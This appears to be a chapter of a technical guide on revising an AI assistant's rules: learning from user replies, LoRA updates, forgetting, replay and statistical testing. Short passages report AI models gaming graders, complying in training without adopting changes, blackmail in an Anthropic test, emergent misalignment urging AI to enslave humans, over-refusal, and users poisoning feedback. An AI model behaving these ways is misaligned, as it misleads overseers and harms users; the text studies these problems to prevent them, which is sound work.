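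Varied prompts help the assistant apply a rule to unfamiliar questions, but they may also favour a model that optimises for the grader instead of the rule. Narrow training also has well-documented failures, so it is probably sensible for the developer to keep the variety and run tests like those of Højmark and colleagues on versions saved during training.

### Users' replies as the signal

Users give a deployed assistant feedback without being asked when they complain, rephrase their questions, ask for changes or say thank you. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses these replies to train the model through a form of self-distillation. The teacher sees the user's next message, whereas in PolicyAlign it sees the written rules.

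Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the assistant answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user objects that they asked for one word. The method shows the model the original question together with the objection and recalculates the probability of each token in the first answer. The training signal for token $i$ is

$$A_i = \log\frac{p_i^{\text{with reply}}}{p_i^{\text{without reply}}}$$

where the two probabilities are the model's own for that token, with and without the user's reply in view. If the comma after "Yes" had a probability of 60% before the objection and 5% with it in view, $A_i$ is about −2.5, and training makes the comma less likely. "Yes" itself keeps its probability or gains. When the user simply changes the subject, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the model learns almost nothing. Nobody has to label anything or train a reward model.

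Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations chosen because they contained feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions, with no loss in mathematics, coding or knowledge. Training on randomly chosen conversations raised the scores less, to 50.7 and 84.5, and slightly lowered the score for mathematics and coding. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval but lost a little in mathematics and coding.

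Two further experiments are closer to a change of rules. In one, the researchers introduced three compatible preferences one at a time, for 500 interactions each. The model learned each new preference and kept the earlier ones. In the other, a simulated user switched from wanting short, casual answers to wanting detailed, professional ones after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned.

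That is fast, but language models played the users and judged the results, and most of the preferences concerned style. A user who wants shorter answers says so consistently, but users do not consistently want what a specification requires. The method follows whatever feedback it gets, so someone who complains that the assistant won't discuss stress pushes it towards the new rules, while someone who writes "just tell me which herb works" pushes it back to the old ones.

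### When learning from users decays

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied what happens when such learning continues for weeks. A small Qwen3 model attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The study covered 127 runs, the longest lasting a year.

When the model's work was judged against the true outcome, its score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score reached 55 in a week and fell to 27 a week later. In the year-long runs, a model that judged itself and also received the user's comments peaked at 52 around day 6 and finished at 5.

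Next, a separate model read the users' reactions and decided which attempts had succeeded. One version counted polite thanks as success. When a shopper who had received nothing wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!", it gave the attempt full marks. Three of the five runs with this version collapsed after the first night, though each had learned from only one to three such failures.

Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It misclassified users who gave up or complained politely as successes 1.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% before. After two weeks, four of five runs scored 53 to 60, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although their lessons were still mostly correct. They had received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs that used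 the true outcome. The study doesn't establish whether having fewer lessons caused the decline.

The most relevant result for health advice comes from a customer service test in which customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons still came from failed attempts, because customers thanked the agent without knowing it had failed. After learning from this feedback, the larger of two models completed 4% of tasks, down from 23%. Learning from true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, so bad feedback explains only part of the drop.

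These were tiny models with simulated users, and in the shop they learned little more than how to complete a purchase. A large assistant might decay more slowly. But the point about customers applies to models of any size, because someone who takes a useless remedy for insomnia and sleeps well that night will sincerely thank the assistant.

### Updating every two hours

The code editor Cursor has used feedback that is harder to misread. Its Tab feature suggests a programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts it or doesn't. In September 2025 the company described training the model on these decisions. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward is

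$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when it expects at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next update took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it did make.

Cursor could update its model this often because it handled over 400 million requests a day and because programmers can see at once whether an edit is what they wanted, though an accepted edit may still contain a bug. The assistant gets fewer requests about mental health, and users can't judge its answers to them as quickly. Clinicians would also have no time to read a sample of answers from each update if there were twelve or more a day.

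Fast learning also makes manipulation easier. Suppose 50,000 conversations include 200 about medication doses, and a group of users adds 300 in which they praise the assistant for naming a dose. Their conversations make up 0.6% of all the data but 60% of the data on that topic. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish honest from hostile feedback, and suggest showing the teacher principles along with the user's message. That might help, but they didn't test it.

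For the assistant, it is safer to use users' replies to find answers that need review, then judge those answers against the specification. When a user complains about a refusal or warmly thanks the assistant for a herbal cure, the developer can send the answer to the judge model and, if its verdict is uncertain, to a clinician. The reward then comes from the judge model's or clinician's verdict. Where users are the authority, such as on whether an answer was too long, the developer can train on their replies directly.

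## Fine-tuning in small steps and its effects on earlier behaviour

After full relabelling, the developer goes back to a copy of the model saved before preference training and trains it on the whole dataset. In incremental fine-tuning, the developer instead starts from the deployed model, trains it briefly on data about the changed rules, then tests and releases it. The next revision starts from that released version.

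For the invented assistant, the new data could be the 4,000 reversed pairs and the 2,000 pairs with newly written answers. One pass through them takes about 6% of the compute of a pass through all 100,000. However, the assistant may forget some of what it learned from the other 94,000 pairs, because they are not used in the update and the loss does not directly penalise forgetting.

### Updating every weight or adding an adapter

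Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. At rank 32, $B$ and $A$ together have 262,000, or 1.6% as many. These added weights are called an adapter.

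Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) calculates that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the computing that full fine-tuning does. Full fine-tuning uses a matrix three times for each token: to calculate the layer's output, to pass the error back to the layer below, and to find how each weight should change. LoRA almost eliminates the third step. The saving in memory is larger. Full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model, because it stores several extra numbers for every weight, whereas LoRA needs only slightly more than running the model.

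In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA learned as much as full fine-tuning from small and medium datasets, provided that it was applied to all layers and used a learning rate about ten times higher. It fell behind when a dataset contained more information than the adapter could hold. The assistant's revision is well below that limit. At the article's estimate of about one bit per token, memorising 2,000 new answers of 300 tokens each would take about 600,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, with 3 million parameters at about two bits each, can hold about 6 million bits.

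An adapter is also easy to remove. If the revision goes wrong, the developer can switch the adapter off and get exactly the old model back. Undoing full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the whole model, which takes about 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters, compared with about 170 megabytes for a rank-32 adapter. An adapter is harder to remove once others have been trained on top of it. If the developer trains an adapter in March on top of one from January, the March adapter depends on the January changes, and deleting only the January adapter leaves an untested combination.

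The evidence on whether LoRA reduces forgetting is mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that it does, and traces most of the remaining forgetting to a few strong new directions that LoRA adds to the weight matrices. But in *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text and found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. A developer should therefore choose LoRA for its low compute use and reversibility, and protect earlier behaviour by other means.

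### Why some updates cause more forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a predictor of forgetting that would hold for any training method. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task they trained many versions with a range of settings, some using supervised fine-tuning and others using reinforcement learning. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

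Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left earlier skills almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with large losses in earlier skills, especially mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off on the chemistry questions, so using the larger model did not remove it.

The KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting. In the language models, a curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.71$). In an image-recognition experiment small enough to run about 500 versions per method, it accounted for 96%. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58% in that experiment, depending on the measure. This may be why the results for LoRA conflict, since an adapter restricts how the weights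 change but not how much the model's answers change.

Suppose the assistant has three possible answers to a question about insomnia, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the new rules ban the first. One solution drops it and rescales the other two to 2/3 and 1/3:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/3}{0.2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{0.1} = \ln\frac{1}{0.3} \approx 1.20$$

Another solution gives the third answer every time:

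$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 2.30$$

Both comply fully with the ban, but the second moves the model almost twice as far. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first, because the model samples its own answers and training strengthens those that pass, roughly in proportion to how common they already were. Shenfeld and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with a right-or-wrong reward. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever examples it is given, so if they are all of the third kind, the model ends up at 2.30.

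(These figures put the new model first in the KL formula, as the proof does. Most of the experiments put the starting model first, which would make the KL infinite for a complete ban. In the image experiment the two versions predicted forgetting about equally well, at 93% and 96%.)

The first solution also gives the smallest change to the model that a ban can require, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the old model gave to acceptable answers. If half of the assistant's answers about insomnia already leave out remedies, banning remedies requires a change of at least 0.69. If it gives mental health advice only 1% of the time, making it always do so requires a change of at least 4.6. Requiring mental health advice is therefore likely to disturb other behaviour more than banning remedies.

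Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and also learns from bad ones. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Sampling the model's own answers and fine-tuning on the correct ones worked much like full reinforcement learning. A method that learned from good and bad answers written by other models caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The important difference was therefore the source of the answers. In the image experiment, supervised fine-tuning even caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the labels to keep KL as low as possible.

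A developer can use this without reinforcement learning. Clinicians should correct drafts that the assistant wrote with the new rules in its prompt, rather than write answers from scratch, because the drafts are closer to its usual wording. PolicyAlign fits the same pattern, since its student model trained on its own answers and its mathematics scores barely changed. It is still unknown why a large KL divergence on one task damages performance on others, or whether the relationship holds in the largest models.

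### Partial and uneven loss

*RL's Razor* mostly concerns skills, whereas a revised specification changes preferences. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference with DPO and a LoRA adapter, then continued with a second preference, for four datasets and in both orders. Their score is the share of test pairs in which the trained model favours the better answer more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

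| Dataset | Order of training | First preference, before and after the second stage | Second preference at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% | 57.8% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 83.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% | 58.7% |
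| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction following | 82.4% → 84.1% | 87.9% |

With HH-RLHF, training for helpfulness after harmlessness erased a third of the gain in harmlessness, and training in the reverse order erased two thirds of the gain in helpfulness. With UltraFeedback there was no loss, because honest answers and answers that follow instructions have a lot in common. The gain in harmlessness from PKU-SafeRLHF also lasted, probably because the model learns harmlessness so strongly from that dataset. A preference seems to be most at risk when it was learned weakly and the next one conflicts with it.

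A model's average score can rise even when fine-tuning damages its earlier behaviour. When helpfulness fell from 67.3% to 57.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, the model's average margin in favour of the helpful answer almost doubled, from 0.62 to 1.23. A minority of pairs must have improved a lot while many others got worse. The developer should therefore count how many of the pairs that the revision was not meant to change got worse, rather than rely on a mean score.

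Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients for the two preferences were almost at right angles in all eight runs, which suggests that the second stage did not cause the losses in the table by directly reversing the first stage's changes to the weights. They suspect the cause was indirect drift or the lack of earlier examples during the second stage. A developer who looked for opposing gradients before an update would therefore have had no warning of these losses.

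The two halves of HH-RLHF contained no pairs with reversed labels, so the study shows what may happen to rules that stay the same, but not how easily DPO can reverse a rule.

### Forgetting on purpose

A revision is supposed to make the assistant forget something. Suppose the deployed assistant agrees with 90% of the old labels on every topic. After a perfect update, it agrees with only 10% of the old labels on the 4,000 reversed pairs, so its overall agreement with the old dataset falls from 90% to 86.8%. The score would be the same if an update damaged 3,200 judgements about spreadsheets and travel and left the old rules in force.

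The developer therefore has to measure retention only where the specification still requires the old behaviour. The most informative cases are close to the change, such as a request for methods of self-harm, which the assistant must still refuse, or a recipe with ginger, which it may still give. Published results need the same care. The model that learned from users' replies and quickly reversed a preference did what its users wanted, but it would have scored lower on a retention test.

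It applies to safeguards too. A method that protects everything the model used to do will also protect the outdated rules.

### Limiting change and replaying old examples

The most familiar safeguard is the KL penalty. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to make models safer, with and without this penalty. Models trained without it became much safer but lost significant general ability, while those trained with it kept their abilities but gained far less safety. The penalty applied to the same prompts whose answers had to change, so it limited the intended change.

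It makes more sense to apply the penalty to other prompts, as TRACE does with its retained pairs. This is a form of replay, which mixes earlier examples into the new training. Marek and colleagues write the total loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The replay term can train the model to reproduce the old text, or it can penalise the KL divergence from the starting model's probabilities for each next token.

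They tested both on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct while teaching it Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, from about 200,000 examples. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Replay with the KL penalty prevented almost all of this loss, even when the replayed text came from a different model's training data. Training the model to reproduce that text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn a second new kind of text.

 

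Chen and colleagues rate replay's storage needs as high, but a language model can write its own examples. Marek and colleagues gave Llama only the start-of-text marker, and it produced article titles, stories and program code much like its pre-training data. These samples were as effective as the borrowed text at protecting the model's knowledge. This helps a company that has adapted an open model and never had the original data. Replay also doesn't slow a model's answers, whereas Chen and colleagues note a small delay for methods that add new modules.

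Samples of this kind are mostly articles and code, so they probably preserve the model's knowledge better than its conduct in conversation. To preserve conduct, the developer should collect the deployed assistant's answers to real prompts and replay them. The prompts must exclude mental health and remedies, because the old answers on those topics contain the refusals and herbal cures that the revision is meant to remove.

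A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but halving it roughly doubles the number of training steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could train at a high rate and avoid most of the forgetting. Replay stops working when a model has no spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, while one trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve without loss. Two changed rules contain very little information, so capacity is unlikely to limit a single revision. However, all the models in these tests were small.

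### Choosing safer pairs and safer directions

Some preference pairs disturb a model's earlier behaviour more than others. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (Kim, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gives each pair a risk score. The score rises when the starting model already strongly prefers one of the two answers, when the answers differ greatly in length, and when the pair's vocabulary resembles that of general tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. The paper's method, BALIGN, trains only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores.

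These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, in percentage points:

| Training data | General ability lost | Preference accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.42 | 8.67 |
| Random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 |
| BALIGN's 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data, since a random 5% did almost as well as BALIGN. Careful selection helped the model learn more from the same number of pairs.

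BALIGN would be a bad way to choose the assistant's new training data because it would tend to discard the pairs that teach the revision. In these reversed pairs, the old model strongly prefers the refusal, which is much shorter than the advice the revised model should prefer, and both features raise the risk score. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the loss of safe behaviour to examples whose answers differ most from the model's predictions. Reversed pairs are such examples, so its approach presents a similar difficulty. The developer could use either approach to choose among unaffected pairs, but should keep the reversed ones whatever their scores.

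Null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO), the method that Niu and colleagues propose, keeps all the data and restricts the direction of each update. A layer multiplies its input $k$ by a weight matrix $W$. If the update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta k = 0$ for the inputs that ordinary tasks produce, the layer's output on those tasks stays the same:

$$(W+\Delta)k = Wk + \Delta k = Wk$$

Suppose that ordinary tasks produce the input $(1,0)$ and harmful requests produce $(1,1)$. An update of $(3,2)$ would change the layer's output by 3 on ordinary tasks and by 5 on harmful requests. NSPO removes the part of the update that affects ordinary tasks, which leaves $(0,2)$. The output then stays the same on ordinary tasks and changes by 2 on harmful requests. In a real model, the method finds the directions to protect by running the model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics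 and code.

On Qwen2.5-7B, NSPO reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks from 13.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on the MATH benchmark went from 74.8% to 75.1%. On Llama3-8B, DPO with safety labels lowered the score on school mathematics from 75.4% to 62.6%, whereas the score after NSPO was 76.4%. However, NSPO lowered Llama's win rate on general instructions from 96.2% to 93.2%. An NSPO training step on Qwen took 102 seconds, compared with 94 with no safeguard and 129 with a KL penalty.

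These are strong results for knowledge and reasoning, but none of the 14 benchmarks measured over-refusal. When the researchers used more examples to define what to protect, general ability held up better but safety improved less. For the assistant, the protected examples would have to include the requests about self-harm that it must still refuse. Those requests probably produce inputs similar to those from ordinary questions about anxiety, which would leave NSPO little room to change how the assistant answers the anxiety questions without also changing how it responds to the self-harm requests.

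### LifeAlign's memory of earlier updates

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, designed a method for a long series of updates. It puts 20% of each task's data into a replay buffer and changes the DPO loss so that pairs the model has already learned count for less:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2\log\sigma(m)$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two answers' DPO scores. The paper describes the added factor as close to 1 for new pairs, but it is only 0.25 at $m = 0$, where a pair starts when the reference model is a copy of the current one. At $m = 2$ the factor is 0.014. Well-learned pairs therefore count for much less than new ones, but new pairs also start with a weaker signal than in ordinary DPO.

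After each round of training, LifeAlign edits the LoRA update before adding it to the model. It first discards the weakest components, keeping enough to account for 90% of the update's squared size. It then compares the rest with the updates from earlier tasks and halves any part that lies along the same directions.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on six preference tasks in a row and had a judge model score its answers. By the end, scores on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 9.2 points with plain sequential training and 6.7 with replay alone, but had risen by 1.3 with LifeAlign, which combines a new loss with a step that edits the training updates. LifeAlign's final average was 57.4, about the same as the 57.0 from training on all six tasks together. Most of the benefit came from editing the updates. Scores on earlier tasks hardly changed when that step was used with the ordinary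 DPO loss, but fell by 4.5 points when the new loss was used without it. On a Mistral model, scores on earlier tasks fell by 1.7 points with the full method.

The six tasks covered different subjects, so the experiment did not test a reversed rule, where LifeAlign's editing of the new update could do harm. If an earlier update was $(1,0)$ and the reversal requires $(-2,1)$, LifeAlign halves the first number and applies $(-1,1)$. This cancels the earlier update but makes only half the required change to the first number.

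### Effects that spread and effects that fade

Training a model on a narrow topic can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. This effect did not appear when the code was the same but the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the effect depended on the reason for the code as well as the code itself.

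Later work suggests that adjusting the training schedule is not an easy way to stop misalignment from spreading beyond the narrow task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found none that clearly improved broad behaviour while teaching the narrow task equally well. The model was more misaligned on some questions than on others. Fine-tuning shifted its internal activations in similar directions on the training prompts and the unrelated test questions, which may be how the misalignment spreads.

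The assistant's new examples show good behaviour, so they are much less likely to make it malicious, but they could still teach it too broad a lesson. A few thousand curt refusals to discuss valerian might make it curt about health in general, or unwilling to mention any plant. Giving a short reason in each answer should make the intended lesson clearer, and the developer should check the assistant's manner on unrelated topics after the update. A model may also comply during training without adopting the change, so good answers to training prompts are never enough to show that it has adopted it.

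Later fine-tuning can also weaken an update. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that it tends to return aligned models towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training data. Models trained on more examples of good behaviour behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when the researchers then trained them on bad examples.

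In these experiments, the pre-trained model's behaviour returns, and this may differ from the behaviour under the previous specification. The assistant's ban on remedies may be the more fragile of the two changes, because ordinary web text contains plenty of herbal advice. An update about spreadsheets six months later could weaken the ban without mentioning health. Each later revision should therefore replay some examples of the rules introduced before it.

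If safe behaviour fades, the developer can train it back in. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six fine-tuning methods on four models and found that DPO restored safety best but made the models less useful. Repeated repairs could therefore reduce usefulness more than preventing the loss would.

### Small updates for the invented assistant

The developer should train a LoRA adapter on all layers, using the 6,000 corrected pairs and an equal number of replayed answers. Perhaps 1,000 of the replayed prompts should be close to the changed rules, such as recipes and requests about self-harm, and the other 5,000 should come from the assistant's usual work. The KL penalty should apply only to the replayed answers, with the deployed assistant as the reference model. For an 8-billion-parameter assistant, one training pass would cost about $5 at the rental price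 used earlier.

This combination suits the task because the developer can see exactly which behaviour it protects and can leave out what is outdated. NSPO and LifeAlign are worth the extra work only if behaviour that should stay the same still deteriorates, and LifeAlign's editing step would need an exception for reversed rules. Self-distillation can use the same adapter and replayed prompts, with the added advantage of training on the assistant's own answers.

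Small updates become riskier as they accumulate. In the experiments by Bhandari and colleagues, as in much ordinary practice, each stage uses the model produced by the previous stage as its reference. Limiting how far each update moves the model therefore doesn't limit how far it moves in total. If every later update removed a third of what remained of an earlier gain, as happened to harmlessness in HH-RLHF, only about 30% of the gain would be left after three updates. Replay should slow this loss, but the developer should also keep the last fully trained version and compare every new release with it.

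A fresh run is better when that comparison shows losses that more replay doesn't repair, or when a new specification changes so much that few old examples are safe to replay. It also makes sense when several adapters correct one another and nobody can predict the effect of removing one, or when the developer is about to adopt a new base model, because the old adapters won't fit it.

The cost of computing is seldom a good reason to put off a fresh training run for a small model. Preference training on all 100,000 corrected pairs would cost roughly $50 for the 8-billion-parameter assistant. A fresh run for a large commercial model costs far more, and the developer may also have to repeat every training stage that followed preference training, then retest the whole model. Either run needs a dataset that follows the current rules, so the developer should add each revision's corrections to the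 full dataset as it makes them, including corrections to pairs that the small update didn't use.

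## Testing and releasing the revised model

Training the invented assistant's adapter takes about three hours and costs about $5, but testing and releasing it takes weeks, because the planned tests miss some faults and others appear only after many people have used the model.

The developer should write the tests and set the pass marks before training, while nobody knows which tests the new version will fail. Running the deployed version on them first provides a baseline and identifies any tests of the new guidance that it already passes. Those tests can't show that the training worked.

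| Test | Example for the assistant | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the rule should change | "How do I stop worrying at night?" | Practical guidance instead of a refusal |
| Near neighbours | A request for methods of self-harm, or a recipe with ginger | The same decision as before |
| Over-refusal | "Will chamomile grow in the shade?" | A full, ordinary answer |
| General ability | Mathematics, coding and office tasks | A score within an agreed margin of the old version's |
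| Adversarial prompts | A story in which a herbalist treats the hero's insomnia | No advice on remedies |
| Long conversations | A user mentions poor sleep, then low mood, and twenty messages later asks about a dose | Guidance that stops where treatment begins |
| Situations unlike the training data | The assistant fills an online shopping basket from a list that includes St John's wort | Whatever the people who wrote the rules agreed on beforehand |

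This order starts with decisive tests that take few resources to run. If the assistant still refuses to talk about worrying at night, the developer can retrain it without running the rest.

Graders should also record how complete the answers are, to catch the kind of over-caution that Wen and colleagues found. Some of the long conversations should begin with real replies from the old version. After the release, users will continue conversations that started under the old version, and a history full of refusals may lead the new version to refuse again.

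### When a test stops being evidence

A test predicts a model's behaviour elsewhere only if its prompts are a fair sample of those the model will receive. Training on the test prompts, or on close copies, makes the test a poor predictor, because the model can learn the answers without learning the rule. This happened with Anthropic's blackmail test when Anthropic trained on data that resembled it.

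Using a test to choose between versions similarly makes the chosen version look better than it is. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions that each fail 5% of the time, and tries each on 500 prompts. If their errors are independent, the best one will appear to fail about 3.2% of the time, by luck. On fresh prompts, it will fail about 5% of the time.

The developer has already used 200 prompts to reword the rules and to check the self-distillation teacher, so it needs a second set to test the final candidate. Rewordings of one scenario should all go into the same set. If a failure on the second set leads to more training, the next candidate needs new prompts.

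### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose the old version fails 5% of the time and the developer wants to notice if the new one fails 7% of the time. If each version answers its own independent prompts, the number needed per version is

$$N = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two failure rates. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a false alarm once in 20 comparisons when nothing has changed, which sets the first $z$ to 1.96. A power of 80% means detecting a real rise of this size four times out of five, which sets the second to 0.84. The result is

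$$N = \frac{7.85\times(0.0475+0.0651)}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}200$$

With only 500 prompts per version, the developer would have about a 27% chance of detecting the rise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula of this kind for language models, which a developer can also use to calculate how much collecting several answers to each question would help.

The prompts have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 220 scenarios provide much less evidence than 2,200 separate scenarios. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder, 12,032-question successor to MMLU. The test was too small to reliably separate four of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Kotawala treated questions on the same subject as related, that number rose to six.

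Running both versions on the same prompts usually reduces the number needed. Some prompts are hard for both versions, and when both fail, the prompt reveals nothing about which is better. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by subtracting a term from the square brackets in the formula:

$$2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If $\rho$, the correlation between the two versions' failures, is 0.5, both versions fail on about 31 of every 1,000 prompts, only the old one fails on 19, and only the new one fails on 39. The developer then needs about 1,120 prompts. Because the test is paired, meaning both versions answer the same prompts, the developer writes half as many as it would if each version needed its own set of that size. If the failures are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of answers needed. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found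 that a paired test needed fewer prompts by a median factor of 2.15.

Many calculators give the sample size for two separate groups. Multiplying that figure by $1-\rho$ gives about half the correct number with three of the five formulas and tools that Kotawala checked. In one example, the result is 515 instead of 1,028.

### Errors by the judge model

Having clinicians read both versions' answers to 1,120 prompts would cost $22,400 at the rate assumed earlier, so the developer will probably use a judge model for most of them. Suppose the judge catches a share $s$ of real failures and correctly clears a share $c$ of good answers. If the true failure rate is $p$, the judge will report

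$$\hat p = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $c = 0.97$, true rates of 5% and 7% become reported rates of 6.9% and 8.4%. The gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to about 1.5, and the number of independent prompts needed per version rises from 2,200 to about 4,700.

The developer can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

$$p = \frac{\hat p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

To estimate $s$ and $c$, people label a sample of answers that the judge has also assessed. The correction removes the bias but not the extra noise. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the margin of error should account for the limited size of both the test and this labelled sample.

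It can also mislead when the judge makes different mistakes on the two versions, which is likely after a revision. The old assistant's failures are mostly blunt refusals, which are easy to spot. The new one's may be good advice that gradually turns into treatment. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the old version's failures but only 50% of the new version's. It reports a failure rate of 6.3% for the new version, which becomes 4.3% when corrected with the old version's $s$. The failure rate then appears to have fallen from 5% to 4.3%, when it has actually risen to 7%.

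*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind on real data. Using the same correction for two models gave a confident answer in the wrong direction on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. One of the judges had a quality score, $s + c - 1$, of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Clinicians should therefore label answers from both versions, and the developer should compare the judge's error rates on the two versions before using the same correction for both.

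Updating the judge can change the results too. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) tested this by changing only the model that graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, while keeping its instructions fixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but it got wrong 5.7% of the judgements that the older version had got right. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with people from 56% to 36% under one set of instructions and raised it from 39% to 45% under another. The developer should use the same judge for both versions of the assistant, and rejudge the old answers whenever it changes the judge.

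### Rare failures

Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 independent prompts per version. A small test with no failures is weak evidence, since a model that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 300 prompts in a 300-prompt test.

When a situation is dangerous but uncommon, such as a user hinting at an overdose, the developer should write several hundred prompts about it instead of waiting for it to appear in a random sample. Testing the model on these prompts gives its failure rate in that situation. To estimate how often users will see the failure, the developer has to multiply this rate by how often the situation occurs in real use.

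### Answers that get worse while the average improves

Two versions of a model can have the same score and fail on different prompts. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips, which are questions that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. Accuracy on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions rose by 2.1 percentage points from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3-8B missed 365 (29.3%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly. The net gain implies that about 428 wrong answers became right. On GSM8K, which was much easier for both models, only 2.6% of the right answers became wrong.

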